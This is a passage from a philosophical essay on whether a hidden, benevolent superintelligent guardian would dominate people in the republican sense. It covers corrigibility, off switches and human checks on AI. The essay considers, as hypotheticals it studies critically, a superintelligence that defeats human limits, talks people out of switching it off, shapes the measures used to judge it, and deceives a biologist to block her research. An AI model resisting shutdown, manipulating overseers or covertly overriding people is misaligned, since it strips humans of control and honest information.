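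If the schoolteacher wouldn't mind having a guardian, that harm disappears too, and so does the objection that the guardian's silence misrepresents his options. Pettit would still call him unfree, because the guardian could stop him at will. But the fact that the guardian could stop him doesn't by itself show that his life goes any worse.

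## Could people hold a check on a superintelligent guardian?

If people could stop the guardian whenever they disagreed with it, the schoolteacher would no longer depend on its goodwill, and the republican objection would be much weaker. Sparrow argues in four steps that nobody could have this power over a superintelligence, however friendly it was.

1. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Whoever holds it must justify its use in terms that people accept, and people must be able to check it when they aren't convinced.
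2. The ultimate check on a government is its citizens' capacity to overthrow it.
3. A superintelligence could use its superior intelligence to defeat human attempts to limit its power.
4. So people could not check even a friendly superintelligence, and it would still be their master.

A power that is "hostage to reason" must answer its critics and also be constrained by their arguments. A government that answered every critic at length and then did as it liked would meet only the first requirement. The concealed guardian doesn't meet even that one, because it never explains itself to anyone.

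The same is true of a superintelligence that acts as "executive rather than legislature", an idea Sparrow takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It would carry out people's decisions only as long as it chose to.

Step 2 may put too much weight on revolution. Citizens usually get bad decisions reversed by going to court or voting, and Sparrow presumably means that these milder checks work because a government that ignored them would face something worse. But overthrow is less dependable than it sounds, even against human rulers. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that people could bring down a despot just by withdrawing the taxes and obedience that sustain him. Pettit calls this a fallacy. People who together keep a regime going may have no shared plan for stopping, and without one, nobody can count on the others to join in. Still, a coordinated strike could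 weaken a despot, who needs soldiers and clerks, whereas even a perfectly coordinated one would leave the guardian as powerful as before because it doesn't need anyone's help.

Sparrow calls step 3 "an article of faith" in the literature on superintelligence, and he assumes it without trying to prove it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that how likely AI systems are to seize power depends on empirical questions about the technology and its surroundings, which philosophers are often poorly placed to answer. A brilliant machine with no connection to the outside world might be easy to unplug. In the case of the concealed guardian, step 3 is true by assumption, because no human institution can shut the guardian out. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all, but this advice comes too late for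 people who already have a guardian.

### Is the master the machine or its makers?

Step 4 assumes that a machine can be a master. Pettit's definition of an agent allows for this, but some writers doubt it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no wills and therefore cannot dominate anyone. They think government by algorithm might even reduce domination, since it would leave less to officials' discretion and moods. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens need equal influence over the bank's officials, or the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators".

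Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, also looks for the people who hold power through the machine. A loan applicant assessed by a credit-scoring system depends on its developers and on the bank that uses it. No single programmer has much power over the applicant, but Maas argues that the developers and the bank together do. They are also hard to hold to account, because a system that learns from data may reject an applicant for reasons that none of them chose or can reconstruct.

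This seems right about today's credit-scoring systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall short, and the workers typically cannot contest this. Leading republicans would say that the firm is the master and that the algorithm gives it its power over the workers.

The guardian doesn't need anyone standing behind it in this way. Pettit distinguishes agents that take plans from agents that make them. His example of plan-takers is a team of lifeguards with set responses to a few emergencies, such as a rip current or a swimmer with cramp. A local council that works out for itself how to make the roads and beaches safer is a plan-maker. The guardian is clearly a plan-maker too, because it foresaw where the biologist's research would lead and worked out for itself how to stop her.

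The makers would also be masters if they kept some means of directing the guardian. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson argues that frontier AI could produce unprecedented concentrations of political, corporate and military power. A few people secretly directing a guardian would be an extreme case of this. If the makers gave up control permanently, as Tegmark imagines, they may be to blame for giving everyone a master, but they would be subject to it too.

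Sparrow suspects that many people who write about friendly AI find it convenient to equate freedom with non-interference, because the republican conception would raise awkward questions about the organisations that fund them. Those organisations already have vast power over the users of their products. He may be right about the writers' motives, but that wouldn't show that their conception of freedom is wrong.

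### Six tests of authority

Rost examines a superintelligence that is much easier to defend than the concealed guardian. Everybody knows about it, and a constitution limits it to a particular job, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human institutions may override it and must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. He then applies six tests and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them.

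| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to govern, for reasons that people can assess? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone impose consequences? | Failure that technical progress might cure |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might cure, though this is contested |
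| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and constrain it? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might cure |
| Resilience | Would the wider system survive if it failed? | Structural failure that better design might cure |

A structural failure, in Rost's sense, comes from the gap in ability between the machine and its overseers, so it would persist however engineers built the machine. Subsidiarity fails because the machine's remit tends to grow. Legislatures give it more to do because it does well, or a crisis tempts everyone to let it exceed its powers. Rost thinks independent review of the machine's boundaries might help limit this growth, and that several AIs checking one another might help with resilience.

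Corrigibility bears most directly on whether people could hold a check on a superintelligence, and Rost leaves that question partly open. A corrigible superintelligence would accept correction that it could resist. It might do so because it shares people's belief in such limits, or because it concludes that keeping human trust is worthwhile. In either case it chooses to be corrected, which a republican would hardly call a check. A superintelligence built so that it could not resist would be different, but Rost says nobody has demonstrated this for a machine of that ability.

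Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the institution's success partly to Roman society, which expected the dictator to step down and could punish him if he didn't. If Cincinnatus had been stronger than the rest of Rome put together, his resignation would have depended on his goodwill alone.

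Rost responds to the objection that the tests, which come from democratic and republican theory, were bound to go against a superintelligence. He replies that they give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't condemn everything. He also asks whether each failure shows a fault in the machine or a limit of the theory. The objection would matter more if the tests had to settle whether a superintelligence should govern, but a republican test is appropriate for the narrower question of whether it would dominate people.

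### Does contesting a power require a comparable mind?

Rost traces the two failures that need new theory to an assumption in theories of government that he calls cognitive comparability, which is that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. People can contest an interference only if they can tell that it is arbitrary, and they can assess a justification only if they can follow it. A diligent enough reader can work through a judge's 200-page opinion because reader and judge think in the same way. A superintelligence might rely on steps that no human could follow, even with full access to its reasoning.

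The ability to stop a power seems to be separate from the ability to judge it. A company board with no engineers on it can dismiss the chief engineer, and a householder who knows nothing about pipes can refuse to let a plumber in. They may make a mistake, as voters often do, but they still have a check. So people would not need minds like the guardian's to hold a check on it if they could refuse it something it needed.

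Understanding still matters, because people have to know when to use a check. They can often judge by results, since nobody needs to follow a government's reasoning to notice a famine. But the guardian has a lot of influence over what people notice, and Rost observes that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures by which people would judge it. It could also talk them out of acting. Suppose people have a working off switch, but the guardian gives them an excellent argument against using it whenever someone reaches for it. If the arguments are sound, people are keeping the guardian for good reasons, but if they are manipulative, the guardian is interfering with the choice to switch it off, and people may be unable to tell which is happening.

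Children cannot effectively contest their parents' decisions either, but other adults can do it for them. Similarly, a second superintelligence might contest the first one's decisions on people's behalf. This could prevent much harm, and Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need machines that check one another. But people would then depend on the second machine, unless they had some control over it. Like the independent device that could force the guardian to serve people's interests, the second machine might satisfy Arnold and Harris without giving the biologist any control.

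Rost's claim therefore seems too strong as a condition on whoever holds the check, but more convincing as a condition on the whole system of oversight. That system must include someone, or something, that can tell when the guardian has gone wrong and that people have reason to trust. Rost also allows that people could be free from domination if constraints were strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference, however capable the machine.

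### Three powers and their remedies

Pettit starts from a more familiar problem. People need a state to protect them from one another, and then need protection from the state. He thinks citizens have to constrain the state together, in a way that also protects each of them, because they disagree about what the laws should be and so can't each write every law. He identifies three powers that would make a state dominating.

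Corralling power is the power to force people to live under a state or to keep them there. A constitution can remove it by forbidding the state to stop anyone from leaving. Everyone has to live under some state, but Pettit regards this as a historical necessity, not a sign of any particular state's power. In a world already full of states, he says, only an invader forces people into its jurisdiction. The guardian resembles an invader because it extended its power over people who already had governments and left them nowhere else to go.

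A state has discriminatory power if it can deal with individuals as it chooses, without treating like cases alike. The remedy is the rule of law. Laws should be general and fairly stable, officials should interpret them uniformly, and people should be able to know and follow them. Pettit adds that this probably requires a division of power, including at least independent courts. The guardian works case by case. Perhaps it would have stopped any other biologist in the same position, but no court can compare the cases.

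A state without either of these powers might still impose any uniform laws it liked. To remove this discretionary power, people need to select those who govern them, by voting or by scrutinising appointments, and to contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. Thomas Simpson objects that the people would then dominate individuals in turn. Pettit replies by comparing citizens to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. Voters likewise have a ready-made plan and expect others to play their part. People have no such plan for controlling a hidden guardian, because nobody knows that they need one.

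Even good democratic controls leave some people unhappy. Pettit gives the example of a decision to build a prison near someone's home. A decision passes his tough-luck test if the people who lose out have good reason to think that they were just unlucky, and that the decision didn't depend on a hostile or indifferent will. It can pass even if a hostile official played a part, provided the system, working properly, would have reached the same decision without the hostility.

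The guardian's goodwill is not enough for it to pass Pettit's test. He uses the test to judge whether a system of shared control protects each person well enough, and people under the guardian share no control. Its defenders might reply that it has no hostility towards the biologist, and that she already puts her rejection down to an unlucky draw of reviewers. But she thinks so because of a false story that the guardian arranged, and she would believe the same story if the guardian hated her. If she knew the truth and could be sure of its goodwill, perhaps she would have good reason to call the decision tough luck, but she would still have no share in controlling the guardian.

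The table applies Pettit's account to three guardians. The one that people can dismiss needs an elected assembly's approval every year, and it actually stops if the assembly withholds approval.

| | Hidden guardian | Open guardian | Guardian that people can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to keep people in | Nobody can leave its reach or ask to | People can ask to leave, and it can refuse | Voters can end its rule for everyone, but individuals still need a right to leave |
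| Power to single people out | It does this routinely, and no court can compare cases | It can publish general rules, but no court can hold it to them | Courts can hold it to general rules if disobedience would cost it the assembly's approval |
| Power to choose the laws at will | It alone decides what to pursue or prevent | People can argue with it, and then it decides | The assembly can withhold approval, but people also need a way to contest single decisions |
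| Tough-luck test | Fails, because people blame luck only through deception | Fails, because the losers share no control and can only trust its character | Could pass, if people share control equally and can appeal |

Dismissal is a crude check on its own. If a town's only doctor treats one family badly, the town can dismiss her, but it may hesitate to do so. If the guardian has prevented three pandemics, voters will forgive it a lot, and the biologist can't expect them to give up its protection for the sake of her grant. She needs a way to appeal that could restore the grant without removing the guardian. The assembly's approval could also become a formality if nobody remembered how to manage without the guardian.

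### Telling people some of it

The guardian might have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as how to make a pathogen. It could perhaps still disclose enough to give people a check on it. Pettit doesn't discuss such arrangements, but his remedies suggest what each would achieve.

Suppose the guardian announces that it exists and publishes its rules, but never reveals which events it caused. One rule might let it stop research only when it expects more than a million deaths. People could debate the rule and plan their work around it, which partly meets Lovett's demand for known constraints. But the biologist could not find out whether the guardian had blocked her grant, so she could not argue that her project fell outside the rule. If the guardian writes the rules itself, people have only a promise from their master. Citizens would gain some influence over the guardian's aims if an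 elected assembly wrote the rules, but they would still have to take its word that it obeyed them.

The guardian could also wait thirty years and then release a full record of what it did. Historians could then assess its judgement, and people could revise its rules or dismiss it if they had the means. Such a long delay would mostly empower later generations, who would be relying on records that the guardian had kept. The prospect of release would restrain the guardian in the meantime only if someone could eventually act on what the records showed. The biologist might learn why she never got to study her virus only in old age, when a grant would be of little use to her. A one-year delay would help her much more, because she could still contest the decision and apply again.

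The guardian could also tell a council of twelve people everything and let them veto its plans. A working veto would be a real check and could stop an interference before it happened. But the council would hold that check, and the biologist would depend on twelve people she had never heard of. They could let the guardian interfere with their rivals but not their friends. If the guardian chose the members, it could pick people who would always agree with it. Electing the members for fixed terms would help with both problems, but voters would have to know about the guardian, even if they left the details of the pathogen to the council.

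### Do existing states fail too?

Every state keeps secrets, and no ordinary citizen can stop an army. If the republican standard condemns all governments, it seems to give people no special reason to object to the guardian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem of "cheap domination", where a theory makes domination an unavoidable part of social life and it is then hard to see why anyone should complain of it.

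Central banks show how people can oversee a power without running it. In Rost's account, legislatures keep monetary policy away from politicians, who are tempted to create inflation for short-term gain. But the bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its officials have to testify, and politicians can replace its leaders through appointments. The legislators don't need to know as much as the bankers, because staff economists can help them and anyone can see whether inflation is on target. These checks also work somewhat independently, so even if the bank explains its decisions badly, its officials may still face hard questions and its governor may be replaced.

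Intelligence services are closer to the guardian because they keep their operations secret. In many democracies, a committee of legislators questions them in private. The public doesn't learn everything the committee hears, but it knows that the services exist and broadly what the law allows them to do. This combines published rules with a small informed council whose members voters can remove. A service that secretly blocked the biologist's grant would at least be taking a risk, because an official might tell the committee and people might lose their jobs.

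Such oversight can be weak. Rost cites the criticism that the European Union has plenty of formal checks on its Commission but too little effective political contestation. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a Commission proposal about the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support, and the rules would have allowed it to go ahead anyway. A republican can say that people under such institutions suffer some domination, and that stronger checks would reduce it.

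As Rost says, this prescription "loses its target" with a superintelligence, because the domination comes from the gap in ability, not from a badly designed institution. Reform could still work on a guardian that needed something from people, like the one that needs an assembly's approval every year. But somebody would have to build in that dependence before the guardian could do without it.

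## Does a guardian dominate if it will almost certainly never do wrong?

Even if people have no check on the guardian, its defenders can point out that it is very unlikely to do wrong. That is most of what matters on Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer's well-developed theory of freedom, which holds that a person's freedom falls as the probability of interference rises. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson pressed a similar view against republicans in their 2007 article *Freedom from Fear*. On this view, a guardian that is almost certain to leave the schoolteacher alone takes away almost none of his freedom.

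The theory distinguishes particular freedoms from overall freedom. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, explains that a particular freedom has no degrees. Either somebody prevents the schoolteacher from joining the choir on Tuesday or nobody does. Overall freedom does have degrees, because it depends on how many actions a person can perform in combination, now and later. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, gives the example of a highwayman who demands your money or your life. You can still keep either, but you can no longer keep both. A future combination counts for less the more likely other people are to block it.

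Carter and Kramer's explanation of what is wrong with having a master works only if masters make interference more likely. In a passage Goldwater quotes, Carter says that, as a matter of empirical fact, they always do, other things being equal. That is a safe generalisation about slaveholders, but the guardian is imagined as an exception to it.

Kramer also answers Pettit's example of the charming servant, who seems to gain freedom by fawning on her master. In an example that Moen retells, Barry the bully won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has grovelled to him for a while. Ernest was already free to eat the apple after grovelling, so grovelling gives him no new freedom. Barry also makes him less free overall, because Ernest can no longer perform any combination of actions that includes eating the apple without grovelling first.

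This seems a fair account of Ernest's trouble, and it means believers in the probability view needn't approve of flattery. But nobody grovels to a guardian they have never heard of, so the schoolteacher loses no combinations in this way. Most slaveholders make their slaves less free on both theories, while a hidden guardian that leaves someone alone makes that person less free only on the republican one, so the guardian is a better test of what the two sides disagree about.

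### The gentle giant

Kramer had already imagined a similar case in his 2003 book *The Quality of Freedom*. As Boccacci retells it, a giant is born in a village, so strong and intelligent that she could subject everyone else to her will. She loathes the idea of interfering with anybody, and the chance that she ever will is effectively zero. She moves to distant hills to avoid even meeting the villagers. Kramer thinks it would be wrong to call the villagers unfree. He concludes that power reduces freedom only if it will probably be exercised.

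A republican reply is available in a passage from *On the People's Terms* quoted by Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. Pettit supposes that he has come to think it wrong to interfere with you. He says he might still come to prefer interfering, through weakness of will or malice, and that only external checks can contain his domination over you. The giant's loathing is also internal to her, and nothing else keeps her in the hills. Pettit does make an exception for an internal check that disables someone, as a phobia does. If the giant's loathing were like that, he could agree with Kramer about the villagers, but then the case would no longer show that unused power is harmless. (A guardian that was incapable of wanting to do wrong would need separate treatment.)

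The giant is also easier to excuse than the guardian because she has gone away, while the guardian stays, watches everyone and sometimes acts. Carter and Kramer count any prevention, even justified prevention, as a loss of freedom, so they would agree that the biologist lost some freedom when she lost her grant. The giant is a good parallel only for people like the schoolteacher.

Boccacci takes a case from the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin in which Sue can reach her flat only by lift. In one world, Tania stands in front of the button. She is strong enough to stop Sue, and no law restrains her because the country is in anarchy, but she always steps aside. The other world is the same except that Tania doesn't exist. Sue gets home equally reliably in both. Republicans say she is freer without Tania, while Carter and Kramer would have to say she is equally free.

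Boccacci accepts that the amount of freedom may be the same but thinks domination makes it less valuable. He points out that the value of being free to do something differs from the value of doing it. A non-smoker may see no value in smoking and still value the fact that the choice is hers. On this view, someone could accept Kramer's measurements and still object to the guardian.

It is harder to say how the schoolteacher's freedom has become less valuable. If freedom were valuable only as a means, he would seem to have lost nothing, because he can still achieve the same ends just as successfully. The loss would have to be in the value freedom has apart from its uses. Boccacci cites Berlin's observation that people struggling against an oppressor may not have in mind anything particular they want to do once they are free. Someone who feels the same about the guardian thinks it is bad to have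 a master at all, and largely agrees with the republicans except on how to measure freedom.

### A billion to one

Suppose the guardian has a one in a billion chance each year of wrongfully interfering with the schoolteacher. Otherwise it leaves him alone, and it stops anyone else who would wrong him. In a second world there is no guardian. The schoolteacher encounters a hundred strangers, each of whom has a one in ten thousand chance per year of wronging him, for instance by robbing or defrauding him. The law forbids this and usually punishes it, and citizens share control of the state that makes the law.

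If the strangers act independently, the chance that at least one of them wrongs him in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>100</sup>, or about 1%.

| | With the guardian | With the hundred strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong in one year | 0.0000001% | About 1% |
| Chance of at least one wrong in eighty years | About 0.000008% | About 55% |
| Who can interfere without facing any check? | The guardian | Nobody, if the law works reasonably well |
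| Ranking by probability of wrongful interference | Far freer | Less free |
| Republican ranking for vertical freedom | Less free | Freer |

His yearly risk is about ten million times higher among the strangers. Someone who measures freedom by probability should therefore find the two worlds easy to rank, whereas the republican ranking is surprising.

Republicans can say that a stranger who robs the schoolteacher does not have the power to interfere with him at will. As Moen reports, Pettit and Skinner ask institutions to ensure that nobody can interfere with impunity, not to make interference impossible. One critic, Keith Dowding, replies that people often get away with breaking the law, and that nobody would ever be free if freedom required perfect enforcement. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett therefore defend a moderate republicanism, on which it is enough for everyone to know that the law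 generally punishes such interference. By that standard, the schoolteacher can have adequate protection against the strangers and still be robbed, in which case he would be the victim of a crime and could call the police.

These facts concern his horizontal freedom, his freedom in relation to other people. The guardian protects this better than the law does, at least in the sense that robberies stop. But vertical freedom is his freedom in relation to whatever governs him, and the guardian governs him without any check. The one-in-a-billion chance of wrongdoing describes how the guardian is disposed to use its power, not how much power it has, and it could do the same things to him if the chance were one in ten.

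The comparison also depends on which preventions the figure counts. Suppose the guardian rightly stopped two people in every hundred each year, as it stopped the biologist. Setting aside what the law itself prevents, an average person would then have about a 2% chance each year of being stopped from doing something, which is worse than living among the strangers. Carter and Kramer have to include these cases because they count every prevention. A defender who counts only wrongful interference gets the smaller number by building a moral judgement into the measure of freedom, and critics have often accused republicans of this.

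One person's risk also doesn't show whether people would be wronged separately or all at once. If each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wronged each year, the average is eight wrongs a year. The guardian could make about eight separate mistakes a year, or it could have a one-in-a-billion chance each year of turning on everybody at once. The schoolteacher's own risk is the same in both cases, but in the second nobody would be left to help him. Strangers seldom pose this second kind of risk, because they rarely all do wrong together.

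How anyone could know the guardian's chance of doing wrong also depends on whether the risks to different people are connected. If its mistakes would be scattered, an honest record of how it treated everyone in a single year would be good evidence of its reliability. But if the danger is that it turns on everyone at once, a century without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly chances above about 3%. Its defenders would need some other reason to believe that the chance is one in a billion, and people who don't know the guardian exists cannot look for such a reason.

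### An existing power and one that might arise

Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in 2008. According to Bryan's *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021), Pettit called his position "bounded probabilism". Under this position, if an agent already has an unchecked power over someone, republicans object to it even if the agent is very unlikely to use it. If the power does not yet exist, republicans should be concerned only to the extent that it is likely to come about. For example, if a man might one day raise a private army, his neighbour doesn't lose her freedom now, and she needn't worry unless there is some real prospect that he will raise one.

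In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes two kinds of possibility to explain why probability should matter on one side of this line and not on the other. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or it may be possible *that* an agent with such a power will come to exist, or that an existing agent will acquire it. In both cases you have a reason for concern that varies with the probability of interference. In the first case you are also already in somebody's power, which remains a second reason for concern however small the probability becomes.

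The probability view and Pettit's view can differ even when the chance of wrongdoing is the same. Suppose that in one world the guardian exists and has a one in a billion chance of wronging the schoolteacher next year. In another there is no guardian, but there is a one in a billion chance that somebody will build one next year and that it will wrong him. If everything else is equal, the probability view ranks the two worlds equally. For Pettit, the schoolteacher has a master in the first world and only might acquire one in the second.

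Pettit drew the distinction partly to answer Kolodny, who calls republicans "possibilists" and says they worry that "there is some counterfactual world" in which a person doesn't treat you well. Pettit replies that a power is a feature of the actual world, although it is visible only if someone uses it. Kolodny comes close to conceding this, since he says having power over someone is partly a matter of what one can do to them.

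This is a good answer to the charge that republicans object to mere possibilities, but a less complete answer to Kramer. He can agree that the giant has real power over the villagers and still deny that it makes them less free, just as a dam above a village has a real capacity to flood it without making anyone unfree. Republicans have to add that the giant, unlike the dam, has a will, so the villagers do what they like only because she lets them. The distinction between possibilities won't persuade anyone who thinks this difference is unimportant.

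### Could a crowd be a master?

The hundred strangers raise a further problem for republicans, because they could gang up on the schoolteacher. The police may be able to stop any one of them, but perhaps not all of them together. If an agent dominates people by being able to interfere, whatever its intentions, then any group that could overpower the schoolteacher by combining seems to dominate him already.

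Simpson develops this with two cases in which three masters live near a slave and it takes two of them to interfere with him. In the first case, one master is eager to interfere, but the other two are benevolent and refuse to join in. Simpson says that each benevolent master dominates the slave, because either could make interference possible by changing his mind. In the second case, all three are benevolent. Two of them would have to change their minds, but the slave still does what he wants only with their joint permission, and he would still be wise to keep on good terms with them. Simpson calls this "polyadic" domination, in which several people hold the power together, although none of them holds it alone and they don't form an organisation with a will of its own.

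Simpson gives a more realistic version. A Dalit, a member of a group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he can deal with any single attacker, but an angry Brahmin, a member of the highest caste, is looking for someone to join him in an attack. The Dalit is plainly dominated. Later, every villager comes to reject the caste system, and he draws water without a thought of danger. But only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit denies that a master's convictions can make a slave free. Simpson argues that, to be consistent, Pettit must say that the Dalit is still unfree, and so is everyone who lives among other people.

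Pettit needs people to hold powers together in this way, because he relies on citizens' ability to resist the state together, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson compares holidaymakers who could form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. Together they have the power to save him even before they form the chain, although none of them could do it alone. So if citizens can act together against the state, they can also act together against any one person, and they dominate him. If they can't, the state dominates everybody. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible.

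In his version, Kolodny asks whether you would suffer encroachment if every other will, including those of corporations and other artificial bodies, turned against you. His answer, as Pettit quotes him, is "quite plausibly" yes. If he is right, domination is inescapable, and the republican objection to the guardian loses most of its interest, because people would be unfree with or without the guardian.

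Lovett and Pettit answered Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* in 2019, and Pettit repeats the core of the answer in 2026. They argue that the possibility of other people getting together to interfere with you doesn't mean that any agent can do so now. Even if each of them would happily join in, they lack the power until they know they have the means, like the nephew before he found the label for his key. Pettit contrasts this with walking into a café full of hostile racists. Because each customer knows that the others will back him if he taunts you or orders you out, they dominate you before anyone speaks.

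Kolodny replies that ignorance of one's power is hardly an external constraint, and that a group's power is likely to become known. Pettit accepts the second point, which shows that domination may well arise but not that it has already arisen.

The answer works well for the reformed village. A villager tempted to attack the Dalit would know that nobody would join him and that some might stop him. One villager's decency, though internal to that villager, is therefore an external check on another's malice. The answer is less convincing for three friends who could agree on an attack in half a minute, and Simpson stresses how little it takes for people to coordinate. He would add that a group attack is at least as frightening as an attack by one person, and that Pettit is merely stipulating a difference.

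Pettit attributes to voters a ready-made plan for resisting a government that abuses its power. This suggests how citizens could control a government without dominating their neighbours, since sharing that plan does not mean they also share one for robbing a schoolteacher.

None of these replies helps the guardian. Simpson discusses a test of Kolodny's that is more lenient towards crowds than Simpson's own. Under this test, an agent dominates if it would succeed in interfering when it willed to, with everyone else's will held fixed as far as possible. Each of the three benevolent masters passes as harmless, because none of them would succeed without an accomplice. But if the guardian willed to stop the schoolteacher from moving house, he would stay where he was. The guardian is a single existing agent that knows what it can do and does not need to recruit anyone, so the conditions that clear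 unformed crowds of domination do not clear the guardian.

Simpson's own conclusion is more favorable to the guardian. He gives up the requirement that freedom come only from external checks and defends the older republican idea that freedom depends on civic virtue. A defender of the guardian could argue that if people can be free while relying on the virtue of millions of fellow citizens, they can be free while relying on the much greater virtue of one guardian.

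Republicans need a difference in kind between living under the guardian and living among millions of other people. It isn't enough that millions of people are unlikely to turn bad together, since by assumption the guardian is even less likely to turn bad. Pettit's account suggests that a person surrounded by decent neighbours doesn't act by anyone's permission, since no single neighbour could withdraw it, whereas the schoolteacher acts by the guardian's permission all day long. But that person still depends on how the neighbours behave as a whole. Moen notes that the norms that keep officials honest could change, as norms often do, and in that sense everyone's freedom depends to some extent on other people's wills.

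### A general nobody has heard of

Even without crowds, the republican standard may imply domination in odd cases. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who maintained a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s as a hobby. The general never threatened anyone, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus accepts that the general made him less secure but finds it counterintuitive that the general made him less free, or that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

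Some republicans avoid this result by holding that domination requires a social relationship. As Bryan reports, Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon hold that domination arises only where people take account of one another when deciding what to do. If someone can act without considering the general, the general doesn't dominate him. Likewise, the concealed guardian wouldn't dominate people who never consider it, though Lovett could still call its power arbitrary because no known rules bind it. If it revealed itself and people began to plan around it, it would start to dominate them.

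Bryan rejects the condition because he thinks that paying close attention to whoever dominates you is a usual symptom of domination, not part of what domination is. If people learned about the general, they would at once have reason to act strategically towards him, but his power over them would not have changed. The condition also fits badly with Pettit's view that someone can dominate people by manipulating their options without their knowledge. The guardian treats the biologist in much this way, so the condition would clear the guardian of domination precisely because its interference is secret.

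Bryan therefore accepts that the general makes people less free, but he excludes several other kinds of threat. An earthquake doesn't make people unfree, because nobody intends it. A power over trivial choices doesn't count unless it affects someone's standing as a citizen. And republicans can ignore possibilities that would require, say, a change in the laws of nature or in human psychology. None of these exclusions applies to the guardian, since it acts on purpose, can affect every basic liberty, and needs nothing about the world to change.

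Bryan then suggests that distant threats can reveal institutional failures. The general's power shows that someone regulated nuclear materials badly, that states failed to enforce their agreements, and perhaps that some countries lack defences against missiles. Republicans already have remedies for such failures, including international inspection and the rule of law. He applies the same reasoning to economic power. Paul Sagar had objected that, on the republican view, the oil producers' group OPEC makes people all over the world unfree because it could raise prices sharply whenever it liked. Bryan replies that republicans should accept that conclusion and reform the global economy. He admits that entrenching so many protections might leave citizens with fewer decisions to make for themselves, which is a loss by republican standards.

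The diagnosis is right for the guardian, but it comes too late to act on. Better institutions could disarm the general or monitor his missiles, but they could not disarm or monitor a guardian that is already beyond human control.

Another difference is that the general makes Gaus less secure, while the guardian makes the schoolteacher much more secure. People who are uneasy about the general may really be reacting to the danger, but any complaint the schoolteacher still has about the guardian's power can't be about danger.

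### Where the two theories part

Among human beings, the two theories may recommend much the same institutions. Moen argues that anyone who wants to increase people's overall freedom from interference should favour well-enforced legal rights, because such rights let people combine actions in many ways they otherwise couldn't. These rights should also enable people to look one another in the eye, which is Pettit's test of freedom from domination.

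Moen thinks republicans can avoid this result only by demanding more robust protection, which depends less on what other people happen to want. Protecting people from one another involves interfering with them, so beyond some point more protection leaves everyone with fewer options. Such robust protection would also require very vigilant citizens, and Moen doubts that a state could encourage so much vigilance while staying neutral between different ideas of a good life.

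The agreement holds because unchecked human power usually leads to interference sooner or later. The guardian is, by assumption, an exception. Someone trying only to reduce the probability of interference might welcome it and let the courts decline, but a republican could not. The theories might agree again for people deciding whether to build such a machine. They couldn't be sure that the chance of wrongful interference was one in a billion, so on either theory they would have good reason to want a way to stop the machine.

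If the figure is one in a billion, the dispute is about whether being in someone's power is itself a loss of freedom, regardless of how likely they are to use it. Sue's lift tests this better than the guardian does, because the guardian also brings great benefits. Anyone who thinks Tania's existence makes no difference to Sue should side with Carter and Kramer, and will find the schoolteacher about as free as anyone could be. A reader who thinks Sue is worse off with Tania there, even though she always gets home, accepts at least part of the republican case. That reader could still choose to live with the guardian rather than among the hundred strangers, because Pettit allows that the probability of interference is also a reason for concern.

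## What if the guardian is incapable of wanting to do wrong?

A guardian with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing wrong can still do it, so its defenders might make the stronger claim that it couldn't want to do wrong. Republicans usually answer praise of a master's character by pointing out that he could interfere if he wanted to. It is less clear that this answer works when the master is incapable of wanting to interfere.

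The constable with a key to every house in town could be incapable of robbing the schoolteacher in several ways. His key to the schoolteacher's house might not fit, so he lacks the means. The key might work, but he finds robbery so repugnant that he could never bring himself to do it. Or he might be willing to rob the house, but the lock opens only when a clerk at the town hall releases it, and she does that only for fires.

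The sentence "he would rob the schoolteacher if he wanted to" is false of the constable whose key doesn't fit and of the one who needs the clerk, because both would try and fail. It is harder to assess for the constable who finds robbery unthinkable. If he really couldn't want to rob anyone, the sentence describes a situation that can't arise. Logicians often treat such sentences as trivially true, but on that reading the sentence is empty, because it is just as true that he would leave the house alone if he wanted to rob it.

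The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, distinguishes the inconceivable from the unthinkable, which suggests another reading. A self-contradictory state of affairs is inconceivable, whereas an act is unthinkable for a person who has the power and skill to do it but cannot bring himself to. We can easily conceive of a constable with the same keys who wants to rob people, and he would succeed. So the sentence is true if it only describes what the constable's keys would let him do. But it then concerns a man with a different character, and it may not show that this constable has anyone in his power.

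| Guardian | "It would interfere wrongly if it wanted to" | Who holds the check? |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the means to do wrong | False | Nobody needs a check on wrongs it cannot commit |
| Its own nature makes wrongdoing unthinkable | Empty if it could not possibly want to; true if the sentence only describes its means | Nobody, because the limit is part of the guardian |
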